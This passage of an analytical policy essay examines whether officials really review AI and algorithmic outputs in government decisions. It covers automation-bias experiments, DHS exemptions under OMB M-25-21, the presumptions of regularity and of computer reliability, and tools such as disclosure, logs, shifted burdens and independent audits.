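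Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested the claim in three experiments in the Netherlands between February 2020 and February 2021, with 2,854 participants in all. Participants imagined sitting on a school board and deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. They saw a written evaluation of each teacher and a number predicting the teacher's future performance. The researchers told one group that an algorithm had produced the number and the other that a person had.

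Participants who thought the number came from an algorithm did not follow it more often in any of the three experiments, as they should have if people defer to computers in particular. In the third experiment, the participants were civil servants, and they followed the algorithm less often than a human expert. The researchers linked this to a scandal that had just been widely covered, in which the Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm that took account of nationality to select benefit claimants for investigation.

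In the second experiment, the researchers gave the teacher with the lowest prediction a traditionally Moroccan name in one group and a Dutch name in the other. Participants were more likely to follow the low prediction when the teacher had the Moroccan name, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern.

These results are a good reason not to presume that an official deferred to a tool merely because it was a computer. They are weaker evidence that officials check what they receive, because someone can follow a colleague's number as uncritically as a computer's. The participants were judging invented teachers, without a backlog of other cases. Kazim and Tomlinson suggest that automation bias may be stronger among officials who are used to a tool and have had no scandal to make them wary. They also cite studies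 in which people relied more on software when they were overworked or its output was hard to verify, and others suggesting that too little work can have the same effect.

Thea Snow's interviews with officials, reported in *From satisficing to artificing*, are also evidence against general deference. The officials most often combined an algorithm's output with their own judgement, sometimes ignored it, and rarely deferred to it. Officials may not notice or admit their own deference, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) reports that officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. So an official who agrees with the tool may have reached the same view independently, but may also have looked less hard for reasons to doubt it.

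Recent experiments with language models have mostly tested whether the models help staff give correct answers. In one, caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles answered difficult questions that clients might ask, drawn from a set of 770. Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49% correctly. Others saw chatbot suggestions whose overall accuracy the researchers varied from 53% to 100%. Experts had verified the answers, so the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong, much as they would in a planted-error test.

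Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises an evaluation of a chatbot for caseworkers, which combined a randomised trial with a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. The chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains on the hardest client scenarios, but they tended to use it less over time.

These findings complicate the case for frequent overrides. If a caseworker alone would answer about half the questions correctly and a chatbot is right 90% of the time, accepting the chatbot's suggestions will usually help the client. Unaided officials also make many mistakes, and *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) gives an estimate that 44% of US food stamp refusals are incorrect. But a statute may require a particular person to decide even when software would be more accurate. The Los Angeles caseworkers were also helping people with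 questions, not exercising a legal power over them. The experiments cannot show whether an official who approves a model's draft refusal has considered the application.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot provide the oversight the policies demand, so the policies make faulty systems look acceptable without fixing them. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite Green in *Rethinking the Loop* (2025) to support the claim that human oversight improves outcomes, which is odd because his article mostly argues the opposite. They also acknowledge that research does not yet show which kinds of oversight work in benefits offices.

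Green's claim about people's abilities now seems too broad, given the Dutch experiments and the gains in Los Angeles. The warning about false reassurance is harder to dismiss, because an agency can require human review without measuring what the reviewers catch.

### Homeland Security and M-25-21

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has relied on the human role in decisions as a reason to keep some of its AI tools outside federal safeguards. The safeguards come from M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum on AI from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess and monitor its effects, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for an agency decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety.

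Under the memorandum, agencies must presume that many uses of AI in policing and immigration are high-impact, but they may document why a particular use is not. In January 2026, DHS had 51 active uses classed as high-impact, 108 classed as not high-impact, and 46 that it had presumed to be high-impact and then exempted, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Law enforcement was the department's most common use of AI, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

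One exempted tool, Palantir's ELITE, uses generative AI to help ICE officers extract information from warrants and criminal records. The department said that ELITE's outputs were "limited to normalized address data" and were not a principal basis for decisions. FedScoop found that the department gave a similar reason for most of the exempted tools, saying that the technology only supported its staff.

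The argument predates the current memorandum. Just Security reported that DHS had treated some uses as not affecting rights because a human reviewed the output. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the Biden administration's version of the policy also included the phrase "principal basis."

Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls the department's reasoning a fallacy because officers cannot unsee an output, and it becomes part of the basis for what they do next. This goes too far, because the definition requires the output to be a principal basis, which is more than an influence. An officer who receives an address from ELITE and then confirms it from two other records has an independent basis for going there.

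Froude's example of surveillance towers on the border is more convincing. The towers' software detects moving objects, determines whether each is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. DHS says the software "merely alerts" them, but agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts largely determine where they go. An agent can still look at the person before making an arrest, so the alert may be a principal basis for sending a patrol without being one for the arrest. DHS would have to assess those two actions separately, and an agent's review before the arrest does not show whether the alert was a principal basis for sending the patrol.

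The memorandum also undercuts any claim that human review is enough by itself, since an AI use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), guidance issued that August by the director of the Office of Personnel Management, explains that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the work. But "asserted human validation or review" does not remove a use from the category. If officials in practice approve the output without looking at the underlying record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

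Kupor also says that when AI recommends rejecting an applicant, the rationale in the file must cite the specific application material, and the selecting official must record an independent conclusion. A rationale that only restates the AI's version without checking it does not count. An official must also be able to trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers.

The guidance covers only hiring and creates no enforceable rights, so a person arrested by ICE cannot rely on it. But it interprets the same words that DHS relies on, and Kupor's office developed it in consultation with OMB. By that standard, DHS would need to describe what officers check before they act on ELITE's addresses, not just state that the tool plays a supporting role.

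Exempting a tool also reduces the evidence about whether its reviewers are effective, because the agency no longer has to test and monitor it as the memorandum requires. In July 2026 US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of DHS, exempted an identity tool for travellers that it had classed as high-impact. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), CBP gave no justification and erased the risk-management information it had published. DHS did explain its exemption of a visa database, and it moved an airport screening tool into the high-impact category.

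Even if every disputed tool were in that category, an agency could comply with the memorandum and still not know how many mistakes its reviewers miss. The memorandum requires monitoring, training and suitable human oversight, but it does not require agencies to publish override rates or plant errors.

### Gaming the measures and the cost to staff

Timing, override rates and planted errors each have their own weakness as evidence. Also, once staff know how their managers measure review, they can produce the right figures without reviewing anything.

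| Evidence | How staff could game it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the file | Leave it open while doing something else | Compare times with the length and difficulty of files |
| Documents opened | Click through all of them | Plant an obvious error in one document |
| Override rate | Change a few minor results to reach a target | Have someone else recheck a sample of overrides and approvals |
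| Written reasons | Have a language model write them | Ask the official to explain a recent case without notes |
| Planted errors | Warn colleagues about the test files | Use new files each time and mix in correct ones |

Managers can also game the measures. An office that wants a high catch rate can plant only obvious errors or tell staff which week the test will happen. Someone outside the office should therefore choose the errors and the dates.

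Targets can also make decisions worse. If officials must spend at least five minutes on each file, they will waste time on simple cases when they could have spent it on difficult ones. If they must override 5% of recommendations, an official who has found only three errors in 100 cases has a reason to change two correct results. The Polish clerks had the opposite incentive, since they feared repercussions from their supervisors. A manager who treats each override as a possible mistake will probably see fewer overrides, whatever the quality of the software.

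Testing whole offices would put less pressure on individuals and take much less staff time. In an office with 50 officials, 100 planted errors would mean two for each person, which is enough for a rough estimate of the office's catch rate but far too few to judge anyone individually. To measure each official as precisely as in the earlier example, the office would need 5,000 planted errors. At ten minutes a file, that would take staff about 830 hours, compared with 17 for the office-wide test.

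Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out that reviewers need time and support to overturn a result, but that agencies often adopt these systems to handle large numbers of cases more efficiently. Reading 1,000 real files at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours. If managers allow 50 hours, the official has three minutes a file, and a low catch rate may reflect that workload rather than carelessness.

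## Who should have to prove that an official decided

Under the presumption of regularity in US courts, the challenger must prove that an official did not really decide, although the agency holds nearly all the evidence. The agency can measure how well its reviewers work, but it rarely needs the results in court.

### The case for leaving the presumption alone

Gavoor and Platt want to narrow the presumption but still think courts need one. They cite the Supreme Court's 2004 remark that government misconduct is "easy to allege and hard to disprove".

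The presumption also protects people whose applications were granted. A family may have built a house relying on a planning permit. If the council had to prove, years later, that a retired official had read the application, a hostile neighbour could put the house at risk just by asking for that proof.

Officials also need to be able to discuss decisions frankly before making them. A lawyer who expects her notes to be read in court may raise her doubts about a plan by telephone instead of writing them down, which leads to worse decisions and leaves less evidence. And a judge who asks how long a minister thought about a case may go on to judge the quality of his thinking, which was the Australian High Court's worry about "active intellectual process".

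Gavoor and Platt add that the presumption respects the oaths that officials swear and spares judges from calling members of an elected government liars. Andrew Mergen, who spent three decades at the US Justice Department, thinks it urgently needs protection, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for 'deference doctrine'* (2025). Reason's *Courts say the Trump administration is shredding the 'presumption of regularity'* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the government never deserved extra trust. Private companies don't get the same benefit, even though competitors can punish them for careless work.

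The strength of the workload argument depends on what a court would demand. Suppose an agency refuses a million applications a year, and one applicant in a hundred alleges that nobody read the file. If officials can answer each allegation from existing records in two hours, the answers take 20,000 hours a year, or about eleven people's working time. If each answer requires two days of preparation and testimony, the agency needs nearly ninety people. That burden is a good reason not to make officials testify about their thoughts, but it hardly justifies refusing to ask who approved a decision, when, and what the software did.

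Courts also rely on the presumption because it is right in most cases, but disputed cases are not typical. An office that decides 1,000 cases and gets 40 wrong is right 96% of the time. If 30 of the 40 people affected by those errors sue, along with 60 of the other 960, a third of the challengers are right.

### Proposals to narrow or replace it

Besides lowering the standard of proof, Gavoor and Platt would confine the presumption to "ministerial" matters, which are routine formalities such as the delivery of a subpoena. An agency could still rely on the presumption to show that its file was complete, but not to defend the decision itself. The president and department heads would benefit most from it, and ordinary employees little or not at all, because senior officials swear a constitutional oath and are closer to the voters.

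Under this sliding scale, a cabinet member with 43 minutes for 700 pages would get a stronger presumption than a caseworker who reads files all day. Senior officials' lack of time is a reason to limit how often lawyers may question them, but it doesn't show that they read everything.

Gavoor and Platt would allow no presumption of regularity for actions that artificial intelligence performs or assists, because only people take oaths and the government's use of AI lacks accountability. That rule was workable in 2022, but now that staff use language models to summarise and draft, it could remove the presumption from most of what an office does. A narrower rule would fit their reasoning better. A court could keep presuming that the official who signed had authority to sign, but require the agency to show that a person did any step that software could have done alone.

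Kranz would make the presumption depend on how an agency reached its decision. Her framework adapts an essay by Patricia Wald, a federal appeals judge, on what judges expect of government lawyers. Under it, a decision deserves the presumption if it shows expertise, comes with an explanation, rests on the agency's true reasons, has a lawful basis, and is consistent with earlier decisions or explains the change. If these features are missing, a court may ask for more documents or order testimony. Warning signs include a very fast process, shifting explanations and experts being sidelined.

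The decisions to cancel the humanities grants would have failed almost every part of this test. But a federal rule might pass even if a language model drafted it in a morning, because a model can produce a thorough explanation that fits the agency's past positions. Speed also becomes a weaker warning sign once every office drafts quickly.

US agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI and class 445 of them as high-impact. In the most ambitious proposal, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Nicholas Caputo (2026), a law and policy scholar at Johns Hopkins University, argues that courts should defer to agencies that audit these systems, instead of deferring to the agencies' expertise. An agency would add a "Model and System Dossier" to the administrative record, describing what the system does, how well it performs, how the agency monitors it and who is responsible for it. If an update significantly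 changed the outcomes or the reasoning, the agency would have to announce and explain the change. A court would then presume that the technical parts of a decision were reasonable, though a challenger could point to a specific flaw.

This would give agencies a reason to test their software, and they could reuse one audit across thousands of decisions. But even an excellent dossier could show a court that a benefits model is accurate without showing whether the official named on a refusal had looked at the case. Caputo partly addresses this by asking agencies to state whether people review each output and whether they use their discretion. He also suggests random checks to catch reviewers who approve outputs too quickly or never override them. The bigger gap is informal use, because the dossier covers systems that an agency adopts. The humanities agency had not adopted ChatGPT. An outsider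 had pasted the agency's grant descriptions into it.

### The loss of trust since 2025

While scholars debated these changes, many US judges stopped believing the government. *Federal Judges Chastise Trump’s Justice Department for “Unlawful,” “Unethical” and “Unseemly” Conduct* (McSwane, Rebala and Astudillo, 2026), published by ProPublica, reviews hundreds of cases in which judges had criticised Justice Department lawyers since President Trump's return to office. In more than 40, the judge mentioned the presumption of regularity by name. The critics included judges Trump had appointed.

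Jordan Ascher gives a higher figure in *What the Presumption of Regularity’s Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action*, which Just Security published in September 2026. By March of that year, the site had identified 90 cases in which courts expressed distrust of the government's factual statements, whether or not they named the presumption. Neither count gives a rate, because neither includes the cases in which the issue came up and the judge believed the government.

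Ascher mainly argues that challengers can now more easily get evidence from outside the official file. The Education Department, for example, said it had laid off staff to become more efficient, while officials said publicly that they meant to shut it down. The court ordered the department to complete its record and allowed limited discovery into the real reason for the layoffs. Such contradictions used to be rare because officials were careful about what they said in public.

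The Supreme Court moved in the same direction at the end of its 2025–26 term in *Trump v. Cook*, which concerned the president's attempt to remove a Federal Reserve governor. The government's lawyer asked the Court to apply the presumption. Chief Justice Roberts responded by quoting his census opinion, which said that judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". Justice Thomas relied on the 1926 Chemical Foundation case to argue that the Court had to presume the president's reasons were valid.

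In Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court’s Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”*, Ryan Goodman and Jake Morganstein-Foley conclude that courts may now look into a president's motives. They concede that the Court may only have set a high threshold for removing officials of an unusual institution. The narrower reading seems safer because, as Ascher notes, the Court has not ruled explicitly on the presumption since 2025 and has repeatedly sided with the administration in emergency orders.

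Nearly all of these cases are about whether officials were honest. They would do little to help someone whose refusal an official approved without reading it. That official may sincerely tell the court that he made the decision, and no colleague will have publicly contradicted him. Judges may also regain their trust under another president, while the software stays in use. Gavoor and Platt think courts should not withhold the presumption from a whole administration, because a judge's finding in one case should not count against the government in the next.

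Legal Theory Blog's *Miller on the Presumption of Regularity During Regime Change* (2026) summarises an essay in which Darrell Miller treats the presumption as a kind of legal fiction that courts may look past to keep the law connected with reality. Miller is writing about Trump's conduct in office, but his reasoning could outlast this administration. It would also let a court stop assuming that somebody read the file once an office has given the reading to a machine.

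### The English presumption about computers

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes a second presumption in English common law. Courts assume that a computer was working properly until someone produces evidence that it was not.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to prove that a computer was working properly before they could use a document it had produced. Parliament repealed the section with effect from 2000, and the older presumption that computers work properly returned. Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty* that the defendant again had to show that the computer was at fault.

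The Post Office prosecuted branch managers using evidence from Fujitsu's accounting system, Horizon, which reported shortfalls that did not exist. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions, and many of the defendants went to prison for theft or false accounting. A branch manager who suspected a software fault needed evidence from inside the system, which the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled.

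Thimbleby, in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, also blames managers who would not accept that the system was unreliable. But the presumption made their denial harder to challenge. Thimbleby says the presumption appeals to courts because impressive machines seem reliable and because it saves the time a technical inquiry would take. Courts presume that officials did their jobs for much the same reasons.

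Reform has been slow. A working group of lawyers and computing experts sent proposals to the Ministry of Justice in November 2020, according to IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020). The ministry did not ask for evidence on the subject until January 2025, and the consultation closed that April. The ministry said in a press release that changing the presumption could help defendants question computer evidence and put more of the onus on whoever supplies it.

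In July 2025 the public inquiry into Horizon published the first volume of its final report. *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in Solicitors Journal, reports that it emerged in August 2025 that the courts service had covered up a fault in its own software that made evidence disappear or seem to disappear. In December 2025 Thimbleby was still proposing an update to the presumption, in *A framework to update the Common Law presumption*. The law does not appear to have changed by late 2026, and the consultation covered only criminal cases.

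### When both presumptions apply

Suppose a benefits office's software calculates that a woman has been overpaid, and an official approves a demand for £3,000. The court presumes that the computer was working if she says the figure is wrong, and that the official checked the figure if she says nobody did.

Each presumption makes the other seem more justified than it is. The computer's figure seems reliable because an official approved it, and the official's quick approval seems reasonable because computers are usually right. But the check matters only when the computer is wrong, and an official who has seen hundreds of correct figures may have stopped checking. To win, the woman may need error reports showing that the software failed and review records showing that the official missed the error, and the office holds both.

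The presumption about computers could also support the one about officials. If the office produces a log showing that the official had her file open for eight minutes, a court may presume that the log is accurate because it is computer evidence.

A correct finding that the computer worked may be of little use. The software that unlawfully cancelled Australian welfare payments did what its designers intended. A language model that makes up a job a visa applicant never had may have no fault that an engineer could find. In both cases, it is more useful to ask whether the output was right and whether a person with the power to change it had checked it.

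### Six tools

The simplest tool is a sentence in each decision disclosing what software did. Adding it takes almost no effort and addresses Dooling's objection that nobody can challenge a use of AI they cannot detect. The sentence has to be specific enough for a lawyer to check, such as a notice that a computer cancels payments automatically at a certain step, rather than "we may use automated tools." Disclosure fails when the person writing the notice doesn't know what happened, as was the case with the acting chair of the humanities agency. It also doesn't prove what the official did.

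The decision-maker can cover that part by signing a statement that confirms they made the decision personally and lists what they read. This takes a few minutes and proves who accepted responsibility, and the official could lose their job over a false statement. But an official who thinks a glance is enough will sign in good faith, and Peter Dutton signed forms stating that he had considered everything. Staff may also sign for a busy superior, as they did on the Giordano wiretap. The statement is better evidence if the official has to write down a view before seeing the software's answer.

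Preserved prompts and logs are better evidence of what happened and in what order. The prompt about the humanities grants shows what ChatGPT was asked, whatever anyone said about it later. Storing such material is cheap, but it may contain personal data or an official's half-formed thoughts, so a judge might have to read some of it in private. Caputo suggests confidential disclosure to the court and the challenger's experts when a supplier claims trade secrets. Logs don't help when people work on paper or on their own phones, or when the agency deletes them. Courts could discourage deletion by assuming that missing records the agency should have kept would have counted against it.

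Changing the burden of proof gives the agency a reason to produce the evidence it has, though it creates no new evidence. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, proposed a limited version in a lecture to government lawyers, *AI and Public Law* (2025). He suggests that where there are signs of a systemic problem with automated decisions, courts could require the public authority to explain how the system works and what results it produces, because the authority has that information. He would also start the authority's duty to disclose relevant facts before a claim begins. Claimants in England normally have at most three months to sue, and Sales thinks courts should be more willing to extend that limit when the system is opaque.

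If the burden shifts to the agency, the agency will sometimes lose because its records are poor, even though its official decided properly. Dividing the burden according to what each side can know would be fairer, though this too would help only people who sue. The agency should have to prove who made the decision and what the software contributed. The challenger should still have to prove that an official who had the file ignored it, unless outcome figures or test results give the court a reason to doubt the office's reviews.

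The harshest remedy is to invalidate the decision. If a statute names an official to decide and someone else does, the decision has no legal effect, even if the official would have agreed. This rule gives people a reason to find out who decided, though it doesn't by itself help them prove it. For example, Nicholas Giordano's lawyers could get the recordings excluded by showing that the wrong official had approved the wiretap.

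Invalidity can be very disruptive when one fault affects thousands of decisions, including some that people have relied on. Sales expects courts to look for orders that give an authority time to repair its system, and Caputo would often send decisions back without cancelling them first. Invalidity can also achieve little, because the right official may sign the same decision the next day, or the same evening, as Dutton did. Sometimes it hurts the citizen, as a similar rule hurt Joseph Pintarich when the tax office disowned its letter. A deeming provision, which makes the computer's output the official's decision, can stop the rule from applying at all.

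Independent audit is the only one of the six that can find a problem nobody outside the office suspects. An auditor can compare the software with the statute, recheck a sample of files and plant errors to see whether they are caught. Audits take little staff time (about 17 hours for the office-wide test described earlier), but the auditors need access and technical skill. Caputo would combine in-house teams with outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, because in-house auditors may overlook the same problems their colleagues do. The Australian agencies' own quality checks missed the unlawful cancellations for that reason. An audit describes an office's general performance, so it cannot prove what happened in one person's case.

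### What each tool would have exposed

In the table, "before" means a tool would probably have revealed the problem without a lawsuit, "after" means it would have helped only once someone sued, and "no" means it probably would not have revealed the problem. The ratings assume a specific disclosure, an ordinary signed statement and a burden that shifts once some sign of trouble appears. For invalidity, "after" means the rule gives a challenger a reason to make a court ask who decided. Nobody proved that officials had failed to decide the immigration appeals, the Chinook refusals or any AI-drafted rule, so those rows show what the tools would have revealed if officials had failed to do so.

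| Case | AI disclosure | Signed statement | Prompts and logs | Shifted burden | Invalidity | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty US immigration appeals in a day | No | No | After | After | No | Before |
| ICE detention in New York | Before | No | After | After | No | Before |
| Giordano wiretap | No | No | After | After | After | Before |
| Dutton's visa cancellations | No | No | After | After | After | No |
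| Australian welfare cancellations | Before | Before | After | After | No | Before |
| Canadian refusals using Chinook | No | No | After | After | No | Before |
| US humanities grants | No | No | After | After | After | No |
| AI-drafted US rules | Before | No | After | No | No | Before |

The signed statement does badly because most of these officials would have signed it. The exception is the welfare cancellations, where officers asked to confirm that they had chosen to cancel a payment would have noticed that the system gave them no such choice.

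Disclosure is marked "no" for the humanities grants because it would have revealed ChatGPT's role but not that DOGE had overruled the acting chair. For AI-drafted rules, disclosure is marked "before". The shifted burden is marked "no" for those rules because the burden never shifts if a challenger, without disclosure, has no sign of trouble to show the judge.

Audits would probably have caught the routine failures, where an office did the same thing hundreds of times. They would have been too slow for Dutton's two decisions in one evening or for 1,400 grants cancelled in three days. When a powerful person acts once and in a hurry, the evidence has to come from records made at the time, and a court has to be willing to order their release. An agency that handles many similar cases needs audits more, because few of the people affected will ever sue.

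### Better-documented rubber-stamping

All this might only produce tidier files, because officials can make most of these records look right without considering the case. Courts would then trust the fuller files more, and people whose cases nobody had considered would be worse off than before.

Good evidence supports this objection. ICE's New York office had to complete a signed worksheet for each person it detained, yet for three years it still denied release to almost everyone. More paperwork may also leave an overworked reviewer less time to read.

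The objection is strongest against records that an office writes about itself and weaker against evidence whose result the office cannot choose. An official who hasn't read a file can sign a statement about it but will probably miss a contradiction that an auditor planted in it. In New York, the judge concluded from the outcome figures that practice had not changed, despite the worksheets.

An agency should therefore not earn a stronger presumption just by keeping more records. Before giving weight to a signed statement or a review log, a court should ask whether anyone outside the office has tested which errors the reviewers catch. An office that has never allowed such a test would need other evidence that its official decided.

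If the test shows that reviewers catch almost no errors, the agency could give them fewer cases and more time, or it could ask the legislature for power to let the software decide, with a right of appeal to a person. Letting the software decide may be reasonable for simple decisions that it makes accurately. It would also be more honest than paying officials to approve results they do not check, and the people affected would know that they were appealing a decision made by software.
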